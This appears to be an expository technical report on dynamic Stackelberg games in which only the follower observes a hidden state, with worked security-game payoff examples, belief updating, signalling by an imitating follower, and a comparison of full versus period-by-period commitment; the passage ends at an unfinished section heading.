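# Learning Stackelberg equilibria in dynamic games when only the follower sees the state

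## A leader who commits and a follower who sees the state

In game theory, a Stackelberg game has a leader, who announces a strategy and has to keep to it, and a follower, who hears the announcement and then does whatever is best for itself. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this in 1934 for markets in which one firm sets its output before a rival does, and researchers have since applied the model to contracts, auctions and security patrols. In a dynamic Stackelberg game, the players interact over many periods, and a state of the world, such as how determined a thief is or how much is in a warehouse, may change as they act.

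In this game, the leader can commit to a strategy, but only the follower sees the state. The leader observes only the past actions of both players. It must decide which strategy to announce, and if it does not know how the state changes and how rewards are determined, it has to learn that strategy from experience.

Security patrols are the usual motivation. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2007), in *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries*, describe a guard who has to protect a set of houses and cannot be at all of them. The guard picks the route at random, because a robber who knew the route would choose a house that was not on it. By watching for a while, the robber can work out how often the guard takes each route, but not which one comes next. The guard has in effect announced a randomised plan, and the robber responds to it. Robbers also differ in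 how much they fear capture and how they value the goods, and the guard does not know which kind of robber is at work.

*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) presents the solver behind ARMOR, a scheduling system then on trial at Los Angeles International Airport. *Sequential decomposition of stochastic Stackelberg games* (Vasal, 2020) lists uses of such models by the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service, and for wildlife protection in Uganda and Malaysia. Vasal criticizes most of these applications for treating the encounter as a one-time event, since real attackers return and keep what they know private.

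### What commitment buys in a single period

In the smallest useful example, each player has two actions. The leader chooses D1 or D2 (D for defender) and the follower chooses A1 or A2 (A for attacker). Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's. A payoff is a number for how much a player gains from that outcome.

| State 0 | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| **D1** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D2** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

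The numbers come from the security example in the 2022 version of Vasal's paper, which also has a table for a second state. Paruchuri and colleagues used the same table in 2008 to explain commitment. Vasal solves the game numerically over many periods. The one-period solution below, first for this table and then for both states together, was calculated for this report and can be checked by hand.

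Suppose both players choose at the same time, without commitment. Whatever the follower does, the leader gets one more from D1 than from D2 (2 against 1, or 4 against 3), so D1 is a dominant action. The follower can predict this and chooses A1, which gives it 1 instead of 0, and the leader gets 2. This pair of choices is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair where neither player could do better by changing its own choice alone.

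Now let the leader commit to D2. The follower's best response, the action that gives it the highest payoff given the leader's commitment, is A2, and the leader gets 3. The leader gains from this commitment even though D2 is worse for it than D1 in either column. The commitment must be binding, because once the follower has settled on A2, the leader would prefer to switch back to D1 and get 4. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) points out that in a very similar game, a leader who merely says it will play the dominated action gains nothing, because the follower expects the switch.

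The leader can do better with a mixed strategy, which chooses an action at random with fixed probabilities. Players judge such strategies by expected value, the average payoff weighted by the probabilities. If the leader commits to D1 with probability q and to D2 with probability 1 − q, the follower expects q from A1 and 2(1 − q) from A2, so A2 is a best response as long as q is no more than 2/3. The leader expects 3 + q if the follower plays A2 and only 1 + q if it plays A1. The leader therefore does best with q = 2/3, the highest value at which A2 is still a best response, and earns 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 3 = 11/3, or about 3.67. Paruchuri and colleagues give the payoff for an even mix, 3.5, which is higher than for either pure commitment but lower than this maximum.

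Mixing helps the leader because a small probability of D2 is enough to change the follower's response. The follower's switch from A1 to A2 raises the leader's payoff by 2 in either row. Moving probability from D1 to D2 lowers that payoff by one point per unit of probability, and moving a third of a unit is enough to make the follower switch. The leader therefore gains 2 and loses 1/3, which raises its payoff from 2 to 11/3. Committing to D2 outright produces the same response but loses 1 instead of 1/3.

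All of this requires that the follower know the probabilities but not the draw. If the leader tossed its weighted coin in public before the follower moved, the follower would answer D1 with A1 and D2 with A2. The leader would then average between 2 and 3, so it might as well commit to D2. Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixture is different from randomising over which action to commit to. The patrol meets the requirement because the robber knows how often each route comes up but has to choose tonight's house without knowing which route was drawn.

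At q = 2/3, the follower is indifferent between its two actions. If it chose A1, the leader would get 5/3 instead of 11/3. The standard convention is that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the leader's best commitment together with the follower's best response is then called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, also gives the weak version, in which ties go against the leader. The strong convention ensures that a best commitment exists here. Under the weak rule, the leader would get 3.66 at q = 0.66 and 3.666 at q = 0.666, and could get arbitrarily close to 11/3 without reaching it. The strong solution is fragile, though, because a leader that aims for 2/3 and lands on 0.67 gets only 1.67. Anyone who has only estimated the follower's payoffs should therefore choose q slightly below the estimated threshold.

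Committing to a single action can hurt the leader, as announcing "rock" before a game of rock-paper-scissors would. But a leader who can commit to any mixture of actions never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because it can always commit to its own equilibrium strategy. Every action the follower played in that equilibrium is still a best response, and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, so the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff. In a zero-sum game, the leader's best commitment payoff equals its Nash payoff, so the ability to commit neither helps nor hurts. The state 0 game is far from zero-sum, since both players prefer D2 with A2 to D1 with A1.

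### The game over time

In period t the game is in a state xₜ. The leader chooses an action dₜ and the follower simultaneously chooses an action aₜ. The leader then earns L(xₜ, dₜ, aₜ) and the follower earns F(xₜ, dₜ, aₜ), so each state has its own payoff table like the one above. The next state is x′ with probability τ(x′ | xₜ, dₜ, aₜ). This probability depends only on the current state and actions, not on how the game got there, so xₜ is a Markov state.

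Both players want the largest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor δ, at most 1, sets how much less. The leader's total is

L(x₁, d₁, a₁) + δ L(x₂, d₂, a₂) + δ² L(x₃, d₃, a₃) + …

and the follower's has the same form with F. Vasal uses δ = 0.6 in the security example, so a reward next period is worth 0.6 of the same reward now, and the one after that 0.36. A steady 2 per period, for ever, adds up to 5.

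Mishra, Vasal and Vishwanath (2020), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Stackelberg Security Games*, define this two-player game. The leader's strategy gives the probabilities of its next action for every possible history of both players' actions. The follower's strategy can also use the states it has seen. For any strategy the leader announces, the follower's best response is a whole plan, rather than a single action, that maximises its discounted total reward. The leader looks for the strategy that brings it the most given that response. If the game lasts two or more periods, the answer also depends on whether the leader fixes the whole plan at the start or commits afresh in each period. Vasal's own model is more general, with several followers and a leader who also has a private state, but the security example has one follower and no private state for the leader.

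| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff tables, transition probabilities, starting odds of each state | knows | knows |
| The leader's announced strategy | knows | knows |
| Actions both players took in earlier periods | sees | sees |
| The current state and earlier ones | does not see | sees |
| The other's action in the current period, before choosing | does not see | does not see |
| The leader's own rewards | cannot use during play | – |

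The top row describes the planning problem, where the players know the model. A learner has to do without some of it.

As the bottom row shows, the leader's strategy depends only on actions, so the leader cannot use its own payoffs to infer the state. Those payoffs would often reveal it. In the running example, the leader's payoff from D1 against A1 is 2 in one state and 3 in the other, so seeing it once would be enough. The assumption suits a guard who learns what a theft cost long after the event, but it suits a shopkeeper who counts the till every evening much less well.

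A hidden state that never changes while the same follower plays is called the follower's type. The state in Vasal's security example is a type, because the game starts in state 0 or state 1 and stays there. Mishra and colleagues let the state switch with probability 0.9 in each period. Their paper also prints the state 0 payoffs for both states, which would make the state irrelevant, so the second table below is Vasal's.

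### One commitment for two states

| State 1 | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| **D1** | 3, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **D2** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

D1 is dominant for the leader in this state too. The follower expects 1 + q from A1 and 1 − q from A2, so it plays A1 whenever the leader puts any probability on D1. The leader then expects 3q. Since the follower already plays the action that goes best with D1, the leader gains nothing by putting probability on D2 and loses three points per unit of probability moved there.

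The trouble is that the leader has to choose one q for both states. If it could see the state it would play 2/3 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. Let p be the probability of state 1. The follower knows the state and responds to each separately, so for any q above 0 and up to 2/3 it plays A2 in state 0 and A1 in state 1, and the leader expects

(1 − p)(3 + q) + p · 3q = 3(1 − p) + (1 + 2p)q.

This rises with q, so the leader's best choice in that range is q = 2/3. Above 2/3, the follower plays A1 in both states and the leader's expected payoff is (1 − p)(1 + q) + 3pq. This also rises with q, so the best choice there is q = 1. At q = 0, the follower is indifferent in state 1 and breaks the tie in the leader's favor by playing A2. The leader's optimal q is therefore 0, 2/3 or 1.

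| Commitment | Leader's payoff in state 0 | Leader's payoff in state 1 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 for certain | 2 (A1) | 3 (A1) | 2 + p |
| D1 with probability 2/3 | 11/3 (A2) | 2 (A1) | 11/3 − 5p/3 |
| D2 for certain | 3 (A2) | 1 (A2) | 3 − 2p |

Committing to D2 for certain gives the leader less than the mixture at every p. Compared with committing to D1 for certain, the mixture gives the leader 5/3 more in state 0 and 1 less in state 1. The leader should therefore mix when 5(1 − p)/3 ≥ p, that is, when p ≤ 5/8, and play D1 for certain when p is larger. At p = 5/8 the best probability of D1 jumps from 2/3 to 1, but the leader's expected payoff does not jump, because both commitments give 21/8 there.

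Commitment also gains the leader nothing when p is above 5/8. Without it, the leader would play D1, the follower would answer with A1 in both states, and the leader would still expect 2 + p. When p is below 5/8, commitment raises the leader's expected payoff by (5 − 8p)/3. This gain is 5/3 when the leader is sure of state 0 and falls linearly as state 1 becomes more likely.

The follower's payoff also depends on p. When the leader plays the mixture, the follower earns 2/3 in state 0 and 5/3 in state 1. When the leader plays D1 for certain, it earns 1 in state 0 and 2 in state 1. So in either state, the follower would like the leader to think state 1 is likely.

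With one follower type, the method used for the first table works in general. For each follower action, it finds the leader's best commitment that makes that action a best response, then keeps the best of these commitments. Conitzer shows how to write each search as a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The method scales poorly with hidden types, because with n actions and K types the follower has n to the power K patterns of response. That is four in the running example and more than a million for four actions and ten types. Paruchuri and colleagues report that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of types grows. Their solver replaces the many linear programmes with a single, harder optimisation problem.

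### Games with other gaps in knowledge

The leader in this game knows both payoff tables but not which one applies. A leader who does not know the tables is in a much worse position. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2026) studies a leader who meets a follower of a freshly drawn type in every round and knows neither the types' payoffs nor how often each type turns up. In the running example, such a leader could not work out that the follower switches at 2/3. Garrido-Merchán has a game with the same leader payoffs as state 0, but the follower gets 1 instead of 2 from D2 with A2. The follower in that game switches at 1/2, and a leader who kept the 2/3 commitment would get A1 in reply and earn 5/3.

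Bollini and colleagues call the usual assumption of known payoffs unreasonable, because a defender would have to know the target preferences of every possible attacker. The same objection applies to a leader who is assumed to know Vasal's two tables. This is a good reason to study learning, but the known case still matters because it defines what a learner is trying to find.

In Bayesian persuasion, by contrast, the player who commits can observe the state and the player who responds cannot. The committing player announces a rule for what it will reveal. Garrido-Merchán works through the standard example, in which a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as not, and 30% of defendants are guilty. With a fully accurate investigation, the judge would convict only that 30%. If the prosecutor instead commits to an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty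 defendant and for three in seven innocent ones, the probability of guilt after such a report is exactly one half. The judge then convicts, and the conviction rate rises to 60%. The prosecutor gains by controlling what the judge learns about the state, but a leader who cannot see the state has no such information to reveal or withhold.

The two problems are still closely related. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (2021) notes that if the receiver of the signals commits instead of the sender, persuasion becomes mechanism design, where an uninformed player fixes in advance how it will act on each report from an informed one. The game described here is nearly the same, except that the follower can communicate only through its actions, which also affect its payoff. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) combines the two problems in a model where both players have private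 information and the leader uses commitment both to elicit information from the follower and to reveal some of its own.

In most work on stochastic games, the general name for games with a state that changes over time, both players see the state. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) adapts an existing algorithm to find Stackelberg strategies for these games. In *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025), both players also see the state, but the leader doesn't know the follower's intention.

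In the running example, a leader who saw the state would earn 11/3 in state 0 and 3 in state 1. A leader who cannot see it earns less on average, by p when p is at most 5/8 and by 5(1 − p)/3 when p is larger. The loss is zero when the leader is already sure of the state, and it is largest, at 5/8, when the leader is indifferent between its two commitments. A leader who meets the same follower again may recover some of this loss, because the follower's response to the mixture depends on the state.

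## What the follower's actions tell the leader

To use the follower's actions as evidence about the state, the leader has to store that evidence as it accumulates and interpret it. Interpreting it is harder, because the follower may know that the leader is drawing conclusions from its actions.

### From histories to a belief

In the running example, the two players' actions can combine in four ways each period, so the leader may face 4 histories in period 2, 16 in period 3 and 64 in period 4. Its strategy must specify an action for each one, which gives the leader a great many strategies to choose from even if it never randomises.

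| Period | Possible action histories | Leader's rules for that period, without randomising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The number of histories grows exponentially with time, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of histories. Vasal and Mishra and colleagues give this double-exponential growth as the reason nobody can search the strategies directly. The follower has even more rules, because its choice can also depend on the states it has seen. If the state can change, the follower may face 128 combinations of past actions and states in period 3, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ rules for that period alone.

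Most of the detail in the leader's history doesn't help predict what comes next. If two histories leave the leader with the same odds on the current state, the payoff tables and transition probabilities ahead are the same after both. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) builds a general method on this idea for teams, in which several controllers share one goal but each knows something the others do not. In this method, an imagined coordinator sees only the common information, which is what all the controllers know. The coordinator cannot pick the actions, because the right action depends on private information. Instead, it gives each controller a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each thing the controller might privately know.

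In the smallest example, two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit and pick one of two actions. A strategy for one controller assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so there are 16 strategies per controller and 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator who has already seen the shared bit only needs to tell each controller what to do for each value of its private bit. That makes 4 prescriptions per controller and 16 pairs for each value of the shared bit, or 32 pairs in all. This smaller search still finds an optimal pair of strategies, because any pair can be rewritten as a plan for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

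When the problem lasts many periods, the coordinator is a single decision-maker who cannot see everything that matters. A standard result in control theory is that such a decision-maker can replace its whole history with a probability distribution over what it cannot see. Nayyar and colleagues use this result to prove that a team can do its best with rules that depend on the common information only through that distribution.

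The leader–follower game is an especially simple case because the leader has no private information. Everything it knows is common to both players, so the coordinator's distribution is the leader's own belief about the state. With two states, this common belief is a single number p, the probability of state 1. The leader's prescription is q, the probability of D1. The follower's prescription has one entry for each state, such as "A2 in state 0, A1 in state 1". The follower has seen the same actions as the leader, so it can always work out p too.

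A coordinator can give orders to a team, but a follower with its own payoffs will only carry out a prescription that is in its own interest. Rules based on the belief alone may also leave out some equilibria. *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of a game that has Nash equilibria outside this class. A leader might also want to respond differently to two histories that lead to the same belief, for instance to punish a past action.

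### Updating the belief

Let π(x) be the common belief that the current state is x, and let γ(a | x) be the probability that the follower's prescription assigns to action a in state x. The leader plays d, the follower plays a, and both see the two actions. They then update the common belief in three steps.

Before the actions, the probability that the state is x and that the follower then plays a is π(x) γ(a | x). The leader's own action adds no evidence, because the leader chose it without seeing the state. Dividing by the total probability of a over all states gives the leader's revised odds on the state the follower was in when it acted. The state may then change, so the last step multiplies by the transition probability τ and adds up over the old states:

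π′(x′) = Σₓ π(x) γ(a | x) τ(x′ | x, d, a) ÷ Σₓ π(x) γ(a | x)

Mishra and colleagues use this formula for this same game. For example, suppose the state never changes and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The follower always plays A1 in state 1 and plays it half the time in state 0. State 1 and A1 then occur together with probability 1/2, and state 0 and A1 with probability 1/4. After seeing A1, the leader assigns state 1 a probability of (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3.

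When the state can change, what the leader has learned goes out of date. In the version of the game where the state switches with probability 0.9, a leader who has just learned that the state was 1 assigns probability 0.1 to state 1 in the next period. If it learns nothing more, that probability becomes 0.82 in the following period and 0.244 in the one after, and gradually approaches one half.

The formula is undefined if the follower plays an action that its prescription never allows, because the denominator is then zero. For this case, Vasal and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Signaling equilibria for dynamic LQG games with asymmetric information*, assume that the players learn nothing from the action and update their beliefs only for the possible change of state. Bayes' rule does not imply this assumption, and a leader who interpreted the action differently might give the follower different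 reasons to deviate.

### Why the leader needs a theory of the follower

The prescription γ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the belief update, so the same action can lead the leader to different beliefs under different prescriptions. The table shows the leader's updated belief that the state is 1, starting from even odds, when the state is fixed.

| What the follower does | Belief after A1 | Belief after A2 |
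|---|---|---|
| A2 in state 0, A1 in state 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A1 in state 0, A2 in state 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A1 in both states | 1/2 | Bayes' rule gives no answer |
| A1 half the time in state 0, always in state 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

A leader who watches the follower's actions but has the wrong value of γ will form the wrong belief about the state, and more observations of the same kind may only make it more confident in that belief. The follower's actions are harder to interpret than thermometer readings, because a thermometer's errors do not depend on how the reading will be used.

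Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, identify this dependence as the main obstacle to solving such games backwards from the last period. Solving backwards means working out play at each belief before knowing the players' earlier strategies. If beliefs depend on those strategies, the strategies help determine which beliefs arise and what can be inferred from each action. Their method applies only to games where the belief does not depend on past strategies. Examples include a game where a player's observations reach the other player one period late, and one where each player's private state is drawn each period independently of its previous value.

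In the leader–follower game, the condition would hold if the leader learned each state one period late. The leader would then know the previous state and could compute its belief about the current one from the transition probabilities, whatever strategy the follower had used. The condition fails when the state is a fixed type that the leader never learns directly, as in the running example. The follower's actions are then the leader's only evidence about the type, and what the leader can infer from them depends on the follower's strategy.

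### Commitments that reveal the state

The leader's commitment affects how much it learns about the state. A myopic follower, one that maximises only its current payoff, replies as in the one-period game. If the leader plays D1 with a probability above 0 but no higher than 2/3, the follower plays A2 in state 0 and A1 in state 1, so a single action reveals the state. If the probability is higher than 2/3, the follower plays A1 in both states, and if the leader plays D2 for certain, the follower plays A2 in both. In either case, the leader learns nothing about the state from the follower's action.

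The leader sometimes has to give up current reward to learn the state from the follower's action. At even odds it gives up nothing, because the 2/3 mixture is also the best commitment for a single period. Once p passes 5/8, playing D1 for certain earns (8p − 5)/3 more than the mixture in the current period. But knowing the state would raise the leader's expected payoff next period by 5(1 − p)/3, which is worth 1 − p now at a discount factor of 0.6. In a two-period game against a myopic follower, the leader should therefore keep mixing until p reaches 8/11, or about 0.73.

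### When the follower imitates

Suppose that the game lasts two periods, the state is fixed, the two states are equally likely and the discount factor is 0.6. The leader opens with the 2/3 mixture and assumes that the follower is myopic. If it sees A2, it concludes that the state is 0 and plays the mixture again. If it sees A1, it concludes that the state is 1 and plays D1 for certain. This works well against a myopic follower, giving the leader an expected payoff of 17/6 in the first period and 10/3 in the second, for a discounted total of 4.83.

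A farsighted follower, one that considers how its action will change the leader's behaviour, departs from this in state 0. At q = 2/3, A1 and A2 both give it a payoff of 2/3 in the first period, so it loses nothing by playing A1. In the second period it prefers to face D1 for certain, because it can then reply with A1 and earn 1, compared with 2/3 against the mixture.

| State 0 follower's first action | Period 1 | Period 2 | Discounted total |
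|---|---|---|---|
| A2, which reveals state 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.07 |
| A1, which imitates state 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1.27 |

In state 0, the follower therefore acts as it would in state 1. In state 1, it gains nothing from pretending to be in state 0, because A2 would earn it 1/3 in the first period, compared with 5/3 from A1, and the leader's next commitment would also be worse for it.

The leader now sees A1 in both states and always concludes that the state is 1, even when it is 0. In the first period, it gets 5/3 in state 0 and 2 in state 1, an average of 1.83. In the second period, it plays D1 and averages 2.5.

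| Leader's plan and the follower it meets | Period 1 | Period 2 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, then act on the reply; myopic follower | 2.83 | 3.33 | 4.83 |
| Mix, then act on the reply; farsighted follower | 1.83 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| D1 in both periods; either follower | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.00 |

So the leader does worse by trying to learn from the follower's actions than by ignoring them. All the harm comes in the first period, when the leader gives up some of its D1 payoff because it expects the follower in state 0 to play A2, but the follower plays A1. In the second period the leader gets 2.50, the same as if it had never tried to learn. A leader who is still learning the follower's payoffs can be misled in a similar way, and researchers measure the resulting loss as regret.

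The leader cannot fix this by assuming that the follower always imitates. If it did, it would learn nothing from A1, its belief would stay at 1/2, and it would play the mixture again in the second period. The state 0 follower would then earn 2/3 in that period whatever it had done before, so it would have no reason to imitate. In an equilibrium, the leader's interpretation must match the follower's behaviour, and that behaviour must be optimal given the interpretation.

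In this case, the pair can be found by hand. Let m be the probability that the state 0 follower plays A1 in the first period. After A1, the leader's belief in state 1 is 1/(1 + m), and the leader switches to D1 only if this belief is above 5/8, which means m is below 3/5. But if m were below 3/5, the state 0 follower would gain by playing A1 more often. When m is at least 3/5, the leader keeps mixing and the follower is indifferent. So once the leader has opened with the 2/3 mixture, the state 0 follower must play A1 with probability at least 3/5. Even at m = 3/5, which is best for the leader, the leader expects only 3.93.

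The leader can also do better than playing D1 throughout. The follower has no reason to mislead anyone in the last period, so a leader who opens with D1 and then mixes expects 2.5 + 0.6 × 17/6 = 4.20. The leader can instead discourage imitation by putting less weight on D1 at the start. At q = 3/5, the state 0 follower loses 0.2 in the first period by playing A1 instead of A2, exactly what it would gain in the second, so it no longer benefits from imitation. The leader's payoff from this approach depends on what it can promise about the second period.

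### When the state is a number

Many states are quantities, such as the stock in a warehouse. A belief about a quantity could be any probability distribution, but it stays simple in the linear-Gaussian case, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions, plus normally distributed noise. The cost is usually quadratic, so large errors are penalized disproportionately more than small ones. Vasal and Anastasopoulos study such a game with two players who see each other's actions and each have a private state. Neither player is a leader, but the belief works in the same way.

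Suppose the stock follows x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where u is the follower's action and w is noise with variance Q. Suppose also that the follower's prescription is linear, u = Lx + m. If the leader's belief starts out normal, it stays normal, and two numbers describe it completely: the mean x̂ and the variance Σ. (With several quantities, Σ becomes a covariance matrix, which also records how the uncertainties are related.) The update is

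x̂′ = A x̂ + B u + A G (u − L x̂ − m)

Σ′ = A² (1 − G L)² Σ + Q

The bracketed term in the first line is the gap between the action the leader saw and the action it expected. The gain G sets how far the estimate moves for each unit of that gap. These are the Kalman filter equations, the standard method for tracking a moving quantity from measurements.

If there is a single quantity and L is not zero, G equals 1/L. The leader can then work out the stock exactly from the action, so only the new noise is uncertain and the variance falls to Q. If L is zero, the action does not depend on the stock, G is zero and the variance becomes A²Σ + Q. These cases match the revealing and non-revealing replies in the two-state game.

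When the action has fewer dimensions than the state, it can reveal part of the state. In one numerical example, Vasal and Anastasopoulos use a two-component private state and a one-component action, with A = 0.9 and noise variance 1. If the weights in L stay fixed, the action reveals the same combination of the two components every period. The variance of that combination settles at 1, while the variance of the combination that the action does not depend on settles at 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3.

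In an ordinary tracking problem, an engineer can work out all the variances before the first measurement arrives, because the sensor's properties are fixed. Here L is part of the follower's strategy, so the follower's choice of L determines how much the leader will know. Economists call this signalling. A leader with the wrong L misjudges the stock. For example, if m is zero and the leader believes L is 1 when it is 1/2, an action of 10 makes it think the stock is 10 when it is 20.

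Vasal and Anastasopoulos show that linear strategies and normal beliefs form an equilibrium under certain conditions, but they have no general proof that one exists. The problem is much easier if beliefs do not depend on strategies. For that case, Gupta and colleagues show that, under further conditions on the quadratic costs, there is exactly one belief-based equilibrium and it can be found by solving a sequence of linear equations.

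### When the actions are hidden too

In the games so far, both players have seen all the actions. *Private Inputs for Leader-Follower Game with Feedback Stackelberg Strategy* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2023) studies a game in which each player keeps its own past actions, or inputs, private, but the follower shares its measurements of the state with the leader. In this game, estimating the state and choosing actions can no longer be separated.

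A single controller's action moves the state, but the controller knows its own action and can subtract the effect, so the error in its estimate does not depend on how it acts. Engineers can therefore design the estimator first and the control rule afterwards. A leader who cannot see the follower's input, however, has to guess it. The follower acts on its own estimate of the state, for example by multiplying it by a control gain K. The leader knows K but not the follower's estimate, so it uses its own estimate instead. The difference between the two estimates, multiplied by K, then enters the leader's error directly.

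The leader's uncertainty therefore depends on the follower's control gain, and the best control gains depend on how uncertain each player is. In the linear-quadratic case, the calculation uses two chains of matrix equations called Riccati equations. One runs forwards in time and computes uncertainty, and the other runs backwards and computes future cost. With private inputs, each chain depends on the results of the other.

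*Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) solves both chains together for a zero-sum game in which each player has its own noisy measurements. The method alternates between updating the uncertainty with the strategies held fixed and updating the strategies with the estimation rules held fixed. In the original leader–follower game, the follower can work out the leader's belief exactly because actions are public. Here each player has private evidence, so each has to estimate the other's estimate, then the other's estimate of its own, and so on without end. Guan and colleagues avoid this by having each player assume that the other's estimate equals its own. They call this their most restrictive assumption, and their solution is only an approximate equilibrium.

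Shi, Wang and Xiong (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Quadratic Stackelberg Differential Game with Overlapping Information*, consider a leader and a follower who observe different but overlapping sources of noise. Their main example is an employer who can see its own assets but not a worker's effort, spending or savings. The solution also involves one player's estimate of the other's estimate. But the noise sources determine what each player knows, so neither can use its actions to change what the other learns. Even without signalling, it is an open problem whether the resulting Riccati equations have a solution in general.

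Sun and colleagues avoid the coupling by taking the control gains from the game in which both players see the state and letting each player apply them to its own estimate. They then look for estimation gains that make both players' errors shrink to zero, which a standard numerical routine can find when they exist. The extra cost from any period onwards is a sum of terms that contain these errors, so it tends to zero as that period gets later. This guarantee is modest because their model has no noise and the strategy also drives the state to zero, so the remaining cost would vanish under any strategy that did the same. It is also of little use for the early periods, when the estimates are poor and a player has the most to gain from misleading the other.

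## Committing once or committing again each period

The leader must take some weight off D1 to stop the state 0 follower from imitating. How much depends on what the follower expects to face in the second period, and therefore on how long the leader must keep to its announcements.

Under full commitment, the leader fixes its strategy for the whole game before period 1 and cannot revise it. The strategy sets the probability of each action after every possible history of actions. The follower learns the whole strategy and chooses the plan with the highest discounted total payoff, breaking ties in the leader's favour. The leader chooses the strategy that earns it the most given that response.

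Under period-by-period commitment, the leader announces probabilities for the current period only and must keep to them. In the next period, it updates its belief from the new history and announces again. The follower knows this, so it ignores any statement about next period that the leader will not want to carry out. In equilibrium, after every history, no other announcement for the current period would earn the leader more, given how both players will act afterwards. Vasal calls this a Stackelberg perfect equilibrium.

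In a game of one period the two notions are the same. Two periods are enough to separate them.

### Finishing the two-period example

As before, the state is fixed, the odds are even and the discount factor is 0.6. In the second period the follower has no later play to influence, so it gives its one-period reply to whatever the leader commits to. Three of the leader's possible commitments matter here.

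| Leader's commitment in period 2 | State 0 follower gets | State 1 follower gets | Leader gets in state 0 | Leader gets in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2 for certain | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| D1 with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 11/3 | 2 |
| D1 for certain | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A leader who knows that the state is 0 will choose the mixture, which the state 0 follower likes least of the three.

Let q be the probability of D1 in period 1, and suppose the leader wants the follower to play A2 in state 0 and A1 in state 1. After A1 it will play D1 for certain. After A2 it will play D1 with some probability r, no higher than 2/3, so that the state 0 follower answers with A2 again. The state 0 follower then compares two totals:

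- playing A2 first, which reveals the state: 2(1 − q) + 0.6 × 2(1 − r)
- playing A1 first, which imitates state 1: q + 0.6 × 1

It reveals its state if q ≤ 13/15 − 0.4r. The state 1 follower always plays A1, because A2 would reduce its payoff by 2q immediately and lead to a worse commitment for it later. The leader's expected total payoff is 3.3 + 2q + 0.3r.

A leader who commits period by period cannot choose r in advance. Once it has seen A2, it knows that the state is 0 and plays the mixture. This makes r equal to 2/3, and the follower can work that out. The highest q that prevents imitation is then 3/5, and the leader earns 3.3 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 4.70.

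A fully committed leader can choose r as well. If it sets q to the highest value each r allows, its total is 5.03 − 0.5r, so it should set r to zero. It then plays D1 with probability 13/15 in the first period, promises to play D2 after A2 and D1 after A1 with certainty, and earns 5.03. The promise lowers its second-period payoff by 2/3 whenever the state is 0, a loss of 0.2 after discounting and averaging over the two states. But the promise also lets it play D1 more often in the first period without provoking imitation, which raises its total by 0.53.

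The follower's incentives under this plan are easy to check.

| | Plays A2 first | Plays A1 first |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 follower | 4/15 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.47 | 13/15 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.47 |
| State 1 follower | 2/15 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.73 | 28/15 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.07 |

The state 0 follower is indifferent and breaks the tie in the leader's favour. As in the one-period game, a careful leader would stay a little below the threshold. Each 0.01 reduction in q lowers the leader's total by only 0.02, whereas a q slightly above 13/15 makes the state 0 follower imitate and cuts it to about 3.73.

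The two followers' other possible replies all give the leader less, so 5.03 is the most any plan can earn. Vasal's paper doesn't list these values, but they follow from its payoff tables.

| What the leader can bind itself to | Its best plan against a farsighted follower | Leader's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | D1 in both periods | 4.00 |
| One period at a time | D1 with probability 3/5, then the 2/3 mixture after A2 or D1 after A1 | 4.70 |
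| The whole game | D1 with probability 13/15, then D2 after A2 or D1 after A1 | 5.03 |

Without the power to commit, the leader plays its dominant action in the second period whatever it believes. The follower therefore cannot influence that choice, so D1 is dominant for the leader in the first period too. Committing one period at a time raises the leader's payoff by 0.70, and being able to make promises about the future raises it by another 0.33.

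The gap of 0.33 between the two kinds of commitment assumes that both states are equally likely at the start. If state 1 has starting probability p, the gap is (14p − 2)/15 for any p from 1/7 to 5/8, so it disappears at 1/7. The leader makes its concession in state 0, but most of the benefit comes in state 1, where extra weight on D1 is worth three times as much, so the concession isn't worth making when state 1 is rare.

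The fully committed leader also does better against this farsighted follower than any leader can against a myopic one, where the maximum is 4.83. A leader gives up less to learn the state from a myopic follower, but only a farsighted follower will accept a poor first period in exchange for the promise of a good second one.

### The promise the leader would like to break

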